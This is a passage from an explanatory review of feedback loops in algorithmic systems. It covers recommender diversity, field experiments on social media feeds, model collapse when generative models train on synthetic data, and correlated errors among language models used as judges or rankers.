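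They measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when consumption is spread equally over items and approaches 1 when a single item gets nearly all of it. A higher coefficient therefore means less diversity. For individual diversity, they calculated the coefficient over the items each user had consumed and averaged it across users. For collective diversity, they calculated it over the whole population's consumption of every item.

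At the end of the 24 months, Last.fm users with higher adoption rates had much more even consumption, whichever recommender they used. On Amazon, individual differences were mild, but collective concentration generally rose with adoption. With SpectralCF, the most extreme case, the collective coefficient rose from 0.71 at zero adoption to 0.95 at full adoption. The average Jaccard index between users also more than doubled with SpectralCF, BPR and DCN-V2. On Last.fm, it rose by at most 15%, and collective concentration changed little. The paradox therefore depends on the market and the recommender.

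Much of the difference between recommenders on Amazon was visible before the simulation began. In the initial accuracy tests, the top-ten lists of SpectralCF, DCN-V2 and BPR covered only 1.7%, 4.1% and 7.5% of the items, while those of the other five recommenders covered between 39% and 71%. These three also concentrated demand the most. Testing each recommender on its own would have revealed their narrow coverage, so part of this collective outcome comes from an individual bias that the population then adopted.

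### Snapshots and trajectories

Within each run, however, individual diversity fell over time. The average individual Gini coefficient, which rises as diversity falls, increased from month to month at every adoption rate and on both datasets. Users started with more diversity when adoption was higher, but it still declined.

An example with invented numbers shows how both findings can hold. Suppose the coefficient rises from 0.50 to 0.60 when nobody follows recommendations, and from 0.40 to 0.50 when everybody does. Comparing only the final values, 0.50 against 0.60, makes diversity look higher with the recommender, but diversity has fallen in both cases. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the gain in individual diversity is illusory. Their earlier paper, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), had reported that the loop increases individual diversity.

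Because the runs differ only in adoption rate, comparing them at the same date is the right way to estimate the effect of following recommendations. That comparison still shows a gain after two years, so "illusory" is too strong a word for it. The decline over time also happens at zero adoption, so the recommender cannot be its only cause. The independent choices form their own feedback loop, because the pool keeps filling up with popular items and old favourites.

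The measure may also add to the decline. A person with steady habits might buy three products in the proportions 50, 30 and 20. Their Gini coefficient would be 0 after buying one of each and 0.2 after 100 purchases, even though their habits hadn't changed. If the coefficient covers a user's whole history, as its definition suggests, some of the rise may come from the growing number of purchases.

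The coefficient also measures evenness, not the number of different items, so someone who alternates between two artists counts as perfectly diverse. Barlacchi and colleagues acknowledge this problem with SpectralCF on Last.fm, where listeners spread their attention more evenly over artists they already knew instead of discovering new ones. The increase in collective concentration on Amazon is a more robust result, since it appears both at higher adoption rates and over time.

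### Recommenders that compete for users

These simulations give the whole population one recommender. If people can choose between services, each service collects data only from the users it attracts. Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, analysed what happens when users move towards services that predict their tastes better and services retrain on whoever is using them. They track the total error,

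Σ_i Σ_j β_i α_ij R_i(θ_j),

where β_i is group i's share of all users, α_ij is the fraction of its time the group spends on service j, and R_i(θ_j) is the average error of that service's model for the group. Users reduce the total when they move to a more accurate service, and services reduce it when they fit their current users better. It therefore never rises. Dean and colleagues prove that, apart from fragile ties, the stable outcomes leave each group entirely with one service.

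A small example shows who benefits. On a scale of taste, 45% of users want content at 0, 45% at 1, and 10% at 5. Each service settles at the average taste of its own users, and its error for a group is the squared distance between what it offers and what that group wants.

| Services and positions | Error for those who want 0 | Error for those who want 1 | Error for those who want 5 | Average error |
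|---|---|---|---|---|
| One service, at 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 16.40 | 2.05 |
| Two services, at 0 and 1.73 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 10.71 | 1.31 |
| Two services, at 0.5 and 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.23 |

Both outcomes with two services are stable, because no group would gain by switching. The market's starting point determines which one it reaches, and in the worse one the minority remains badly served. Competition lowers the average error either way, but the group that wants 1 is best off with a single service. Dean and colleagues also found, in a simulation with 50 groups, that the total error fell as services were added but some groups ended up with larger errors than before.

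Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, model users who go to a habitual favourite service with probability τ and otherwise to whichever service is most accurate for them. They judge each service by its accuracy for the whole population, including people who never use it. They prove that when τ is at least one half, in some markets a service becomes arbitrarily inaccurate by this measure, even though a single model could serve everyone well. In this "overspecialization trap", the service can't learn about people who never use it, and those people have no reason to try it.

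In an experiment with census records of 38,221 people in Alabama, five services predicted whether a person had a job. One service was right for only about 60% of the population, roughly 18 percentage points below a model trained on everyone. It closed nearly all of the gap by probing, or querying rival services for predictions about people outside its own audience and training on the results. About 50 of these predictions produced most of the improvement. Training on other models' output also carries risks.

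In the markets that Narang and colleagues construct for their proof, users caught in the trap are well served as long as they stay where they are, because each service fits its own audience. The trap harms anyone who wants to switch, as well as competition between services. In the census experiment, the researchers created the habitual preferences by grouping similar people together, which gave each service a distinctive audience from the start. Whether specialization counts as a collective bias depends on the reference distribution, because each group may see what it wants but little of what other groups see.

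### Experiments on real feeds

Simulations can rerun an entire population, but researchers have to assume how its members choose. Field experiments avoid that problem by changing what real people see. They show clearly that ranking alters exposure, although the direction varies. Barlacchi and colleagues cite field studies of consumption in which recommendations led individuals to buy a wider range of products but concentrated total sales on fewer of them, and others in which recommendations reduced the diversity of what people listened to.

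In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared political content in Twitter's engagement-based feed with that in a chronological feed. Users reported that posts from the engagement-based feed made them feel better about their own political side and worse about the other than posts from the chronological feed did. These are reactions to individual posts, and the researchers say it is unclear whether the effect on attitudes lasts.

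*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* suggests how the retraining cycle could contribute. On X (formerly Twitter), Democrats see many posts that conflict with their values, and they often reply to object. The algorithm learns from these replies as a form of engagement, even though they can signal disapproval, so objecting to a post can bring more like it. The researchers found patterns consistent with this loop but have not tested it causally.

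Effects on attitudes are harder to find. In studies published in 2023, researchers working with Meta changed Facebook and Instagram feeds around the 2020 US election. Some participants got a chronological feed, while others saw fewer reshared posts or fewer posts from like-minded sources. According to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), none of these changes affected polarization or other political attitudes.

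*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned active US users of X (4,965 people, according to Nature Asia) to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on shifted opinions to the right. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had little effect on people who already used it.

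The explanation is partly whom people followed. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm promoted conservative content and demoted posts by traditional media. It also led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. A study that only switches an algorithm off could therefore miss an effect that has already happened, which may be why the Meta experiments found nothing. However, the people who started on the chronological feed may differ from those who started on the algorithmic one, which could account for some of the asymmetry. The researchers detected no change in which party people identified with. The University of St.Gallen, one of the institutions behind the study, suggests that party identity may take longer than a few weeks to change.

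Stray and colleagues tested whether better ranking could reduce hostility between parties. They recruited people to install a browser extension that could reorder, replace or add posts on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. Their analysis covers the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and completed at least one survey. A control group kept the normal feeds. The other participants each got one of five alternatives:

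- more posts with constructive qualities such as compassion and reasoning;
- the same, with insults and outrage pushed down as well;
- posts that defy stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans;
- political posts that a language model predicted both sides would value;
- additional news from credible and ideologically varied sources.

Taken together, the alternatives reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen participant with an altered feed would be less hostile than one from the control group about 50.8% of the time. The gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100. Stray and colleagues compare this with a long-term increase of about 0.6 points a year in the United States. They also note that Piccardi and colleagues found a 2.1-point reduction in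 2025 after ranking hostile posts lower on X for ten days.

The evidence for the reduction is modest. Stray and colleagues had ten primary outcomes, and with ten independent tests there is a 40% chance that at least one passes the 5% threshold by luck. All five alternatives moved the index in the same direction, which favours a real effect, but only the one that also pushed outrage down and the one that added news did so significantly on their own. The researchers found no effect on news knowledge, well-being or support for political violence, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so a less divisive feed need not greatly reduce the time people spend on a platform.

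None of these experiments changed the whole feedback loop. The platforms' recommenders kept learning from users outside the experiments, and creators had no reason to change their posts for a few thousand participants. Stray and colleagues expect a larger reduction if a platform changed everyone's feed, because less hostile users would share less hostile posts and creators would adapt to the new ranking. The effect on sharing is plausible, but creators might also learn to imitate whatever the classifier rates as constructive, much as Gao and colleagues' simulated publishers copied the surface features of winning pages.

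## What happens when models are trained on one another's output?

Generative models can enter a loop much like the recommenders', because developers train them largely on material from the web, and other models generate a growing share of it. Researchers call this generated material synthetic data. Most of their work concerns a single model trained repeatedly on its own output, the easiest case to follow.

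### Rare items disappear first

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes the loss of rare content as the early stage of model collapse. In the late stage, a model's output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually varies much less. The causes include models too simple to represent the data and imperfect training methods, but the limited size of each sample is enough to cause collapse on its own.

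Suppose each generation of a model learns from 1,000 independently drawn items, and one kind of item has a frequency of 0.001. The chance that a sample contains none of it is

(1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.37.

A model that exactly reproduces the frequencies in that sample gives the missing item a probability of zero, so the item can't return without outside data. If the item survives, it faces a similar risk in the next round. The chance that it has disappeared is about 53% after two rounds and 84% after ten. An item that starts at 1% has about an 18% chance of disappearing within ten rounds.

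The item's expected frequency nevertheless stays at 0.001, because the runs in which it becomes more common balance those in which it dies out. Without outside data, each run eventually ends with a single kind of item. Shumailov and colleagues show that an item's chance of being the last survivor equals its original frequency. If two options start at 55% and 45%, the first takes over in 55% of runs. Retraining therefore turns a slight majority into complete dominance by one option, but unlike the majority rule with 101 agents, it doesn't raise the more common option's chance of winning above 55%.

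Continuous data behaves similarly. Suppose a developer fits a bell curve to 100 data points, draws 100 new points from the curve, fits another curve to those, and so on. The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, chooses the parameters that make the data most probable. It slightly underestimates the variance, because it measures the spread around the sample's own average, which is closer to the points than the true average is. The expected variance is multiplied by 1 − 1/100 each time, so after 100 generations the fraction left is

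0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

A typical run keeps less variance than this average. Half of all runs keep less than about 13% of the original variance, and a few unusually wide curves raise the average. Correcting the underestimate holds the expected variance constant, but the typical run still keeps only about 36%. Shumailov and colleagues used the corrected method and proved that the variance shrinks to zero over time.

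The centre of the curve also shifts. In the uncorrected example, its expected squared movement after 100 generations is 63% of the original variance, which equals the curve's average loss of variance. The last model is usually too narrow and centred in the wrong place, although no step favoured moving the centre in any particular direction.

Shumailov and colleagues tested the process on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, had it write continuations of the training passages, trained the next generation on these continuations, and repeated the cycle. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. The first generation scored 34, meaning it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely next tokens (words or parts of words). Later generations did worse, though the decline was small when the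 researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round. The generated text became more typical of what the first model would write, but it also included some passages that model would almost never have produced.

### Replacing data or adding to it

Both worked examples assume that each generation's output replaces all earlier data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) argues that web data is more likely to accumulate, with new synthetic data added to the original data and all earlier output.

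The difference is easiest to see in a linear model, such as a straight line fitted to points. In simplified form, let w_i be the coefficients after round i, and let e_i be the random error that a new batch of data introduces. If the new batch replaces everything, then w_i = w_(i−1) + e_i, and every error enters at full strength. If data accumulates in equal batches, the earlier batches together still give w_(i−1), and the new batch makes up only 1/i of the total:

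w_i = ((i − 1)/i) × w_(i−1) + (1/i) × (w_(i−1) + e_i) = w_(i−1) + e_i/i.

The expected squared error is then proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The table gives the squared error as a multiple of the error of a model trained once on real data. The middle column is a control in which each synthetic set replaces the old data but is as large as the accumulated pool would be.

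| Rounds | Replace with a set of the same size | Replace with a growing set | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

After 100 rounds, the original data makes up only 1% of the accumulated pool. Its share keeps falling, but the error stays bounded because nobody discards the early data. A larger dataset is not enough by itself, since the control's error still grows slowly without limit. A synthetic set that grows faster can also keep the error bounded, but the growth rate needed depends on the fitting method. In an example from *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), each fit has a slight systematic error, and the set has to grow faster than the square of the number of rounds.

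Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast when they trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on simple children's stories. Error on test stories rose when model output replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the result shows the benefit of keeping the initial data but does not show that people must have written it.

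Accumulation worked less well with variational autoencoders, an older kind of image generator, trained on photographs of faces. The error rose, though much more slowly than with replacement. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender but no longer seemed to include glasses and accessories. The original photographs were still in the training data, so keeping a rare feature in the data doesn't guarantee that a model will reproduce it.

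### What counts as collapse?

Whether the face generator collapsed depends on the definition of collapse. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some are based on average error and differ in whether it must rise at all, rise drastically or grow without limit. Others are based on whether variance shrinks, rare data disappear or the model produces content that the original data would never contain.

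Researchers have therefore drawn opposite conclusions from the same graph. In one study of an image generator, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The study called this collapse because the distance had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues said the generator had avoided collapse because the distance had stopped rising. The original language-model experiment can be disputed in the same way, since Schaeffer and colleagues describe its perplexity as settling 12.5 to 50% above the first generation's.

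*Strong Model Collapse* defines model collapse differently. It proves, for a type of regression, that even one synthetic item per thousand can stop larger training sets from improving performance. This is compatible with the accumulation result, because a bounded error need not shrink to zero. Suppose a thousandth of the data comes from a linear model whose coefficient is wrong by 1. Even with unlimited data of this mixture, the fitted coefficient will still be wrong by about 0.001, though hardly anyone would notice an error that small.

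Schaeffer and colleagues also consider how long collapse would take in the model with separate items. The expected time until only one kind of item remains is proportional to the sample size multiplied by the entropy of the original data, a measure of its variety. They estimate that developers using training sets as large as those of today's language models could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse.

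That estimate offers little reassurance about rare content. An item that appears on average once per sample has a 37% chance of being missing from the next sample, whether samples contain a thousand items or a trillion. With larger samples, rarer items are likely to survive, but there are always some that are rarer still. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that rare data will be lost and say it is unclear how much or how quickly. Two of them also worked on the accumulation study, so they are not neutral in this dispute, but their distinction between average error and lost variety is sound.

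### How much outside data is enough?

In May 2026, *Physical Review Letters* published a mathematical analysis of how little outside data is needed to prevent collapse. The preprint, *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), studies exponential families, a class of statistical models that includes coin tosses, the Poisson distribution and simple models of magnets. Fitting such a model by maximum likelihood makes certain averages in the model equal those in the data. When each model is trained on the last one's output, each average is therefore expected to stay the same from one round to the next, although chance moves it up or down. If an average's possible values are bounded, it eventually settles, which happens only when the quantity being averaged no longer varies in the data.

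The researchers show that adding just one outside data point in every round can prevent this, even if there is vastly more synthetic data. For example, suppose a model predicts heads with probability x, and each round's data consists of M tosses from the model and one toss of a real coin that lands heads with probability q. The real toss moves x towards q by about (q − x)/M on average. The random movement from the model's own tosses has a variance of about x(1 − x)/M. Increasing M weakens both effects in the same proportion, so the balance between them doesn't change.

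The same example shows how weak this protection can be. For a fair coin and one real toss per round, Jangjoo and colleagues' formula implies that x is eventually equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. At any given time, the model may be badly wrong about the coin even though it hasn't collapsed. With 100 real tosses per round, and M still much larger, x has a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points around one half. Rare content needs even more outside data, because with one outside data point per round, an item with a frequency of 0.001 would appear in that data only about once every 1,000 rounds.

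In *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, Borkar (2025) draws the same distinction in more general terms. A model that receives no outside data collapses completely. If every round of training includes some outside data, the model is right on average over the long run, but its output is noisier than samples from the real source, an outcome Borkar calls degeneration.

King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) says that one data point prevents collapse "in all cases". Jangjoo and colleagues write more cautiously that the effect depends on the model and the source of the outside data. They also show that a prior, which steers the fit towards values the developer considers plausible, can prevent collapse without outside data in a simple magnet model but not in their Poisson example. Marsili likewise says in Foffano's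 news article about the study, *Lost in Retraining*, that the outcome depends strongly on the fitting method. The team found similar behaviour in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple type of neural network, but has not yet tested large neural networks.

### Learning from other models

A model that learns from other models' output may encounter things missing from its own data. In *What happens when generative AI models train recursively*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) consider several developers who each combine three kinds of data: real public data that they all share, real private data that no other developer has, and synthetic data that all their models publish. In each update, α is the weight of the synthetic data, and β divides the remaining weight between private and public data. The developers reuse the same real data every round but get a new pool of synthetic data.

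For linear models, the average estimates follow the rule

m_t = P r + Q m_(t−1).

Here m_t lists the models' average estimates in round t, and r lists the estimates that each real dataset would give alone. The matrix P contains the weights on the real data, and Q contains the weights on the models' previous estimates. The estimates settle if the spectral radius of Q, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. In the long run, each round multiplies a disturbance by this number. If the developers use only synthetic data, the estimates don't settle and random error keeps growing, as it does for a single model under replacement.

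Suppose some quantity has a true value of 1. Model A has no real data about it and starts at 0, while model B has private data that gives the right value. Half of B's weight on this quantity goes to its private data and half to the synthetic pool, and A has only the pool. Their updates are

a′ = (a + b)/2 and b′ = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (a + b)/2.

A's estimate rises to 0.50, 0.63 and 0.72 in the first three rounds and to 0.96 by the tenth. B becomes less accurate, falling to 0.75 before it recovers. A eventually learns what was in B's private data without seeing it. The calculation would be the same if B's private data were wrong, so errors spread this way as readily as knowledge.

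Vu and colleagues tested the idea with three copies of OPT-350m, a larger version of Shumailov and colleagues' model. They trained one copy on questions about physics, chemistry and biology, one on school mathematics problems and one on school science questions, then retrained all three for 15 generations. Without synthetic data, each model remained worse at the others' tasks. On one task, for example, the specialist had a loss (prediction error) of about 2, while a model that had not trained on that task had a loss of about 3. When half the training data came from the models' shared output, the non-specialist's loss fell to about 2.

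The models therefore gained new abilities and became more alike in performance. Vu and colleagues measured only the loss, so the experiment doesn't show that the models began to give the same answers. Models can perform equally well and still answer differently, just as two students can both score 70% on an exam by getting different questions wrong. Vu and colleagues also generated the synthetic data by prompting the models with questions from the three tasks, which probably made the transfer easier than it would be from a general collection of web pages.

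Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, compared training one model with training several. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. After each round, they pooled and shuffled all the output and divided it equally among the models again. The single model predicted real text best at first. Over ten rounds, groups of four predicted it best on average, as measured by perplexity, and the best number of models rose with the number of rounds. The advantage remained when they replaced 10% of the synthetic data with real text in each round.

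Hodel and West attribute the advantage to diversity, but they define diversity as the number of models and don't measure how differently the models behave. Each of the 16 models also received only a sixteenth as much data per round as the single model, so with the same number of passes through the data, each made far fewer training updates and had less opportunity to drift. Some of the advantage may come from this reduced training. A useful control would be a single model trained on equally small amounts of its own output.

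### Which models supply which

Real models draw on different sources of training data. One developer may use the output of a single stronger model, while another excludes synthetic data as far as possible. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents these choices as a graph with an arrow from each source to every model that learns from it. The paper counts a model as collapsed if its error grows without limit relative to that of a model trained on the same amount of real data.

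Their condition depends on stable sources, which are real data or models that never change. A group of models that receives nothing from a stable source, directly or indirectly, will collapse, and so will every model that keeps learning from the group. In one example, three models learn only from one another, and a fourth combines real data with the output of one of the three. The fourth model collapses too, however large its share of real data, as long as the share of synthetic data doesn't shrink towards zero.

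Collapse in this sense can still be slow. If the closed group's expected squared error grows by one unit per round and the group supplies a tenth of the fourth model's data, the fourth model's error is about a tenth as large, so its squared error grows only about a hundredth as fast, or 0.01 units per round. A stable source can also be inaccurate, since a frozen model counts as stable because its mistakes don't grow, but it may pass on the same mistakes forever.

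A small change to the graph can alter the outcome for many models. In another of Wu and colleagues' examples, a frozen model supplies training data to four others, and none of them collapses. If the frozen model starts learning from one of the four, all five collapse, even though one of them still receives real data directly. That model's developer could not have foreseen the collapse by examining only its training data.

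### When does a network of models settle?

Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, give each arrow a weight. The weight w_ij is the share of model i's synthetic data that comes from model j, so the weights for each model sum to 1. Each model also trains on real data, which may differ between models. The researchers ask whether, after a small disturbance, the models return to a fixed point, where further retraining changes nothing.

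The answer depends partly on how strongly each model responds to changes in its synthetic data. Wei and colleagues define an amplification factor for this, written here as b_i:

b_i = λ_i M_i / [a_i + λ_i(a_i − L_i ε_i)].

The number λ_i is the weight of synthetic data when real data has a weight of 1. M_i measures how strongly a small change in a model that supplies synthetic data affects what model i learns. The number a_i measures how firmly the real data determines model i's parameters, and L_i ε_i is an upper bound on how much less firmly the synthetic data determines them because it differs from the real data. The factor rises with more reliance on synthetic data and falls with more informative real data.

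Multiplying each model's weights by its factor gives a matrix D with entries b_i w_ij. Wei and colleagues prove that if the spectral radius of D is below 1 and a_i exceeds L_i ε_i for every model, the fixed point is locally stable, so any small enough disturbance dies out.

Take two models that each use only the other's output as synthetic data, with factors of 1.5 and 0.5. The rows of D are (0, 1.5) and (0.5, 0), and the spectral radius is

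√(1.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.87.

The theorem therefore guarantees local stability. The first model may enlarge a disturbance by half, but the second then halves the result, so at most 75% of the original disturbance remains after it passes through both. If the first model instead used only its own output as synthetic data, its spectral radius would be 1.5 and the theorem would not guarantee stability. Raising the second model's factor to 0.8 would also remove the guarantee, because the pair's spectral radius would rise to about 1.1.

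The network can still be stable without the guarantee, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. D contains upper limits on the size of each effect but not its direction, so it doesn't account for effects that cancel. For example, if all four entries of a two-model matrix are 0.6, its spectral radius is 1.2. But if one model's effect on the other is actually −0.6, the spectral radius is about 0.85 and disturbances die out.

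The graph affects this test only when the models' factors differ. If every model has the same factor b, the spectral radius of D is b for any graph, because each model's weights sum to 1. When the factors differ, the connections determine whether sensitive models mainly influence one another or pass their output through steadier ones. Applying the test to commercial models would require estimates of their factors, and nobody outside the companies has the data to make them.

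The theory also leaves out the sampling losses described earlier. Each model in it learns from complete probability distributions, so no rare item can go missing by chance. A network that passes Wei and colleagues' test could still lose rare content when its models learn from finite samples.

### Stable but alike

A network can also settle on outputs that are much more alike than its models' real data. Suppose two models have real data with average values of 0 and 1, and each gives equal weight to its own real data and the other model's output. If each model reproduces the average of its training mixture, the fixed point satisfies

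f₁ = (0 + f₂)/2 and f₂ = (1 + f₁)/2,

which gives f₁ = 1/3 and f₂ = 2/3. The gap between the models has shrunk to a third of the gap in their data, and the variance between them to a ninth. If synthetic data made up 90% of the mixture, only about a nineteenth of the gap would remain. The system is stable in both cases, so a check for stability alone would miss the homogenization.

Wei and colleagues generalise this calculation to larger networks. Training on synthetic data reduces the differences between models, and more so in densely connected networks. Groups of models with few links between them can stay different for longer, much as separate conventions survived in the clustered naming games.

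They also retrained four image generators on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten categories such as birds and ships. When the models' real data came from different categories, their output generally became more alike with more synthetic data and denser connections. Measured diversity didn't fall in models retrained only on their own real data and output, but the researchers attribute this to unstable training rather than useful specialization. Models that fail in different ways also count as diverse, so a measure of diversity needs a check on quality. The image experiments varied the graphs and the share of synthetic data, so they support the general pattern but do not test whether stability is lost at a spectral radius of 1.

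Vu and colleagues cite evidence that current language models already give similar answers to creative tasks, but overlap in their real training data could explain this even if they never trained on one another's output. Whether the models' average output shifts depends on how they influence one another. In the two-model example, it stays at 0.5, the average of the real data, because the models influence each other equally. If the first model ignores the second, while the second still gives half its weight to the first, the first stays at 0 and the second moves from 1 to 0.5. The average then falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The population now leans towards the first model's data, although each model would have matched its own data if it had trained alone.

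## What difference does it make that the agents resemble one another?

Agents can distort an outcome together without communicating, because they tend to make the same errors. Averaging many estimates usually makes the result more accurate because overestimates offset underestimates. Agents that run on the same model, or that learned from much the same text, tend to err in the same direction, so fewer of their errors cancel.

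Suppose each of n agents makes an error with variance σ², and the correlation between any two agents' errors is ρ. The variance of their average error is

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n.

With independent errors (ρ = 0) this is σ²/n, which shrinks towards zero as agents join. With identical errors (ρ = 1) it stays at σ². The number of independent agents whose average would be equally reliable is therefore

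n_eff = n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

For 100 agents with a correlation ρ of 0.3, the effective number of independent agents, n_eff, is 100/30.7, or about 3.3. If each agent is typically off by 10 points, the average of 100 independent agents would typically be off by 1 point, but the average of these agents would typically be off by about 5.5. Adding more agents hardly helps, because n_eff can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 3.33 here.

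The formula covers errors that vary from question to question, not an individual bias that all the agents share, which averaging leaves in place.

### A better tool that leaves everyone worse off

Sharing a tool can do harm even if each user is right to adopt it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with an algorithm that gives the same ranking to every firm that uses it. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

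Here is an example with invented numbers. One candidate in a large pool is excellent and the others are equally unsuitable. Each firm's own evaluator independently ranks the excellent candidate first 50% of the time. The algorithm does so 60% of the time, and when it fails, it ranks that candidate second 30% of the time. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the excellent candidate.

| The firm uses | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
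|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluator | 37.5% | 35% |
| The algorithm | 45% | 36% |

The algorithm is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both firms adopt it. Each then has a 36% chance of hiring the right person, down from 37.5% when both used their own evaluators. The loss comes from the firm that hires second. If its rival used the algorithm and hired the wrong person, the next name on the same list is the right one only 30% of the time, while an independent evaluator would be right 50% of the time.

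Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that has this effect, provided the rankings meet two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, a ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. Also, a firm that hires second must do better on average when the firm that hired first used a less accurate ranking.

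The theorem doesn't apply to every better algorithm. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, both firms adopt the algorithm and end up worse off only if it ranks the excellent candidate first between about 58% and 64% of the time. Below that range, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm should keep its own evaluator. Above it, the algorithm is accurate enough to make up for the lost independence.

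Papers also disagree about the size of the loss. In the example, the chance that either firm hires the excellent candidate falls only from 75% to 72%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a tight bound on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) responds to Peng and Garg's argument that monoculture can be arbitrarily worse than independent evaluation. If the example had ten independent evaluators, at least one would rank the excellent candidate first 99.9% of the time, whereas ten firms sharing one list might all overlook that candidate. But the paper argues that the loss is modest if firms can choose rationally whether to share a tool.

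*Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) shows that welfare can improve drastically when firms act strategically on a shared ranking instead of following it naively. In the example, if the firm that hires second ignored the ranking and relied on its own evaluator, the chance that one of the firms hires the excellent candidate would rise to 80%.

The hiring result doesn't carry over directly to information, because two firms can't hire the same person but any number of AI assistants can cite the same page. A closer parallel is exclusion, since a web page that every assistant passes over is like an applicant whom no firm interviews. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had language models rank real résumés in a simulated market where every firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, about 0.3% of applicants would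 get no interview if the firms ranked at random, but around 20% got none when each firm used a randomly chosen language model. Some of those exclusions may be deserved, since careful human recruiters would also agree about the weakest applicants.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Agents that run on different models can still make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a larger set of 349 models and questions with up to ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies.

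Even models that err independently can agree more often than random guessing would predict, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. If three wrong options attract 70%, 20% and 10% of mistaken answers, two such models will choose the same one 54% of the time when both are wrong. Mistakes in the answer key would also make accurate models look alike, since they would all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

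*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that whether models agree more than expected depends on the baseline. Two models that both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more often than their overall accuracy predicts, even if nothing else connects them. Adjusting for difficulty is also tricky, because researchers usually infer it from how many models fail. They would therefore mistake a blind spot shared by all models for a hard question.

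Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured difficulty separately, by how much people disagreed. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the formula gives

9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent judges.

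When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed about equally, the correlation fell to 0.06, so human disagreement explains little of it. By the same measure, human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the three datasets Kohli tried.

A majority vote of the nine judges was right 72% of the time, but Kohli calculated that independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and about 29 of those answers were wrong. Some of these errors may be defensible, because if people split 51 to 49 on an item and all nine models side with the 49, their answers are counted as nine correlated mistakes.

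*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found similar dependence in ten open-weight judges, which together provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges would. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. Ignoring the dependence also leads researchers to find significant results too often. In repeated samples of 100 comparisons, a test that treated all votes as independent gave a significant result 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that allowed for the dependence.

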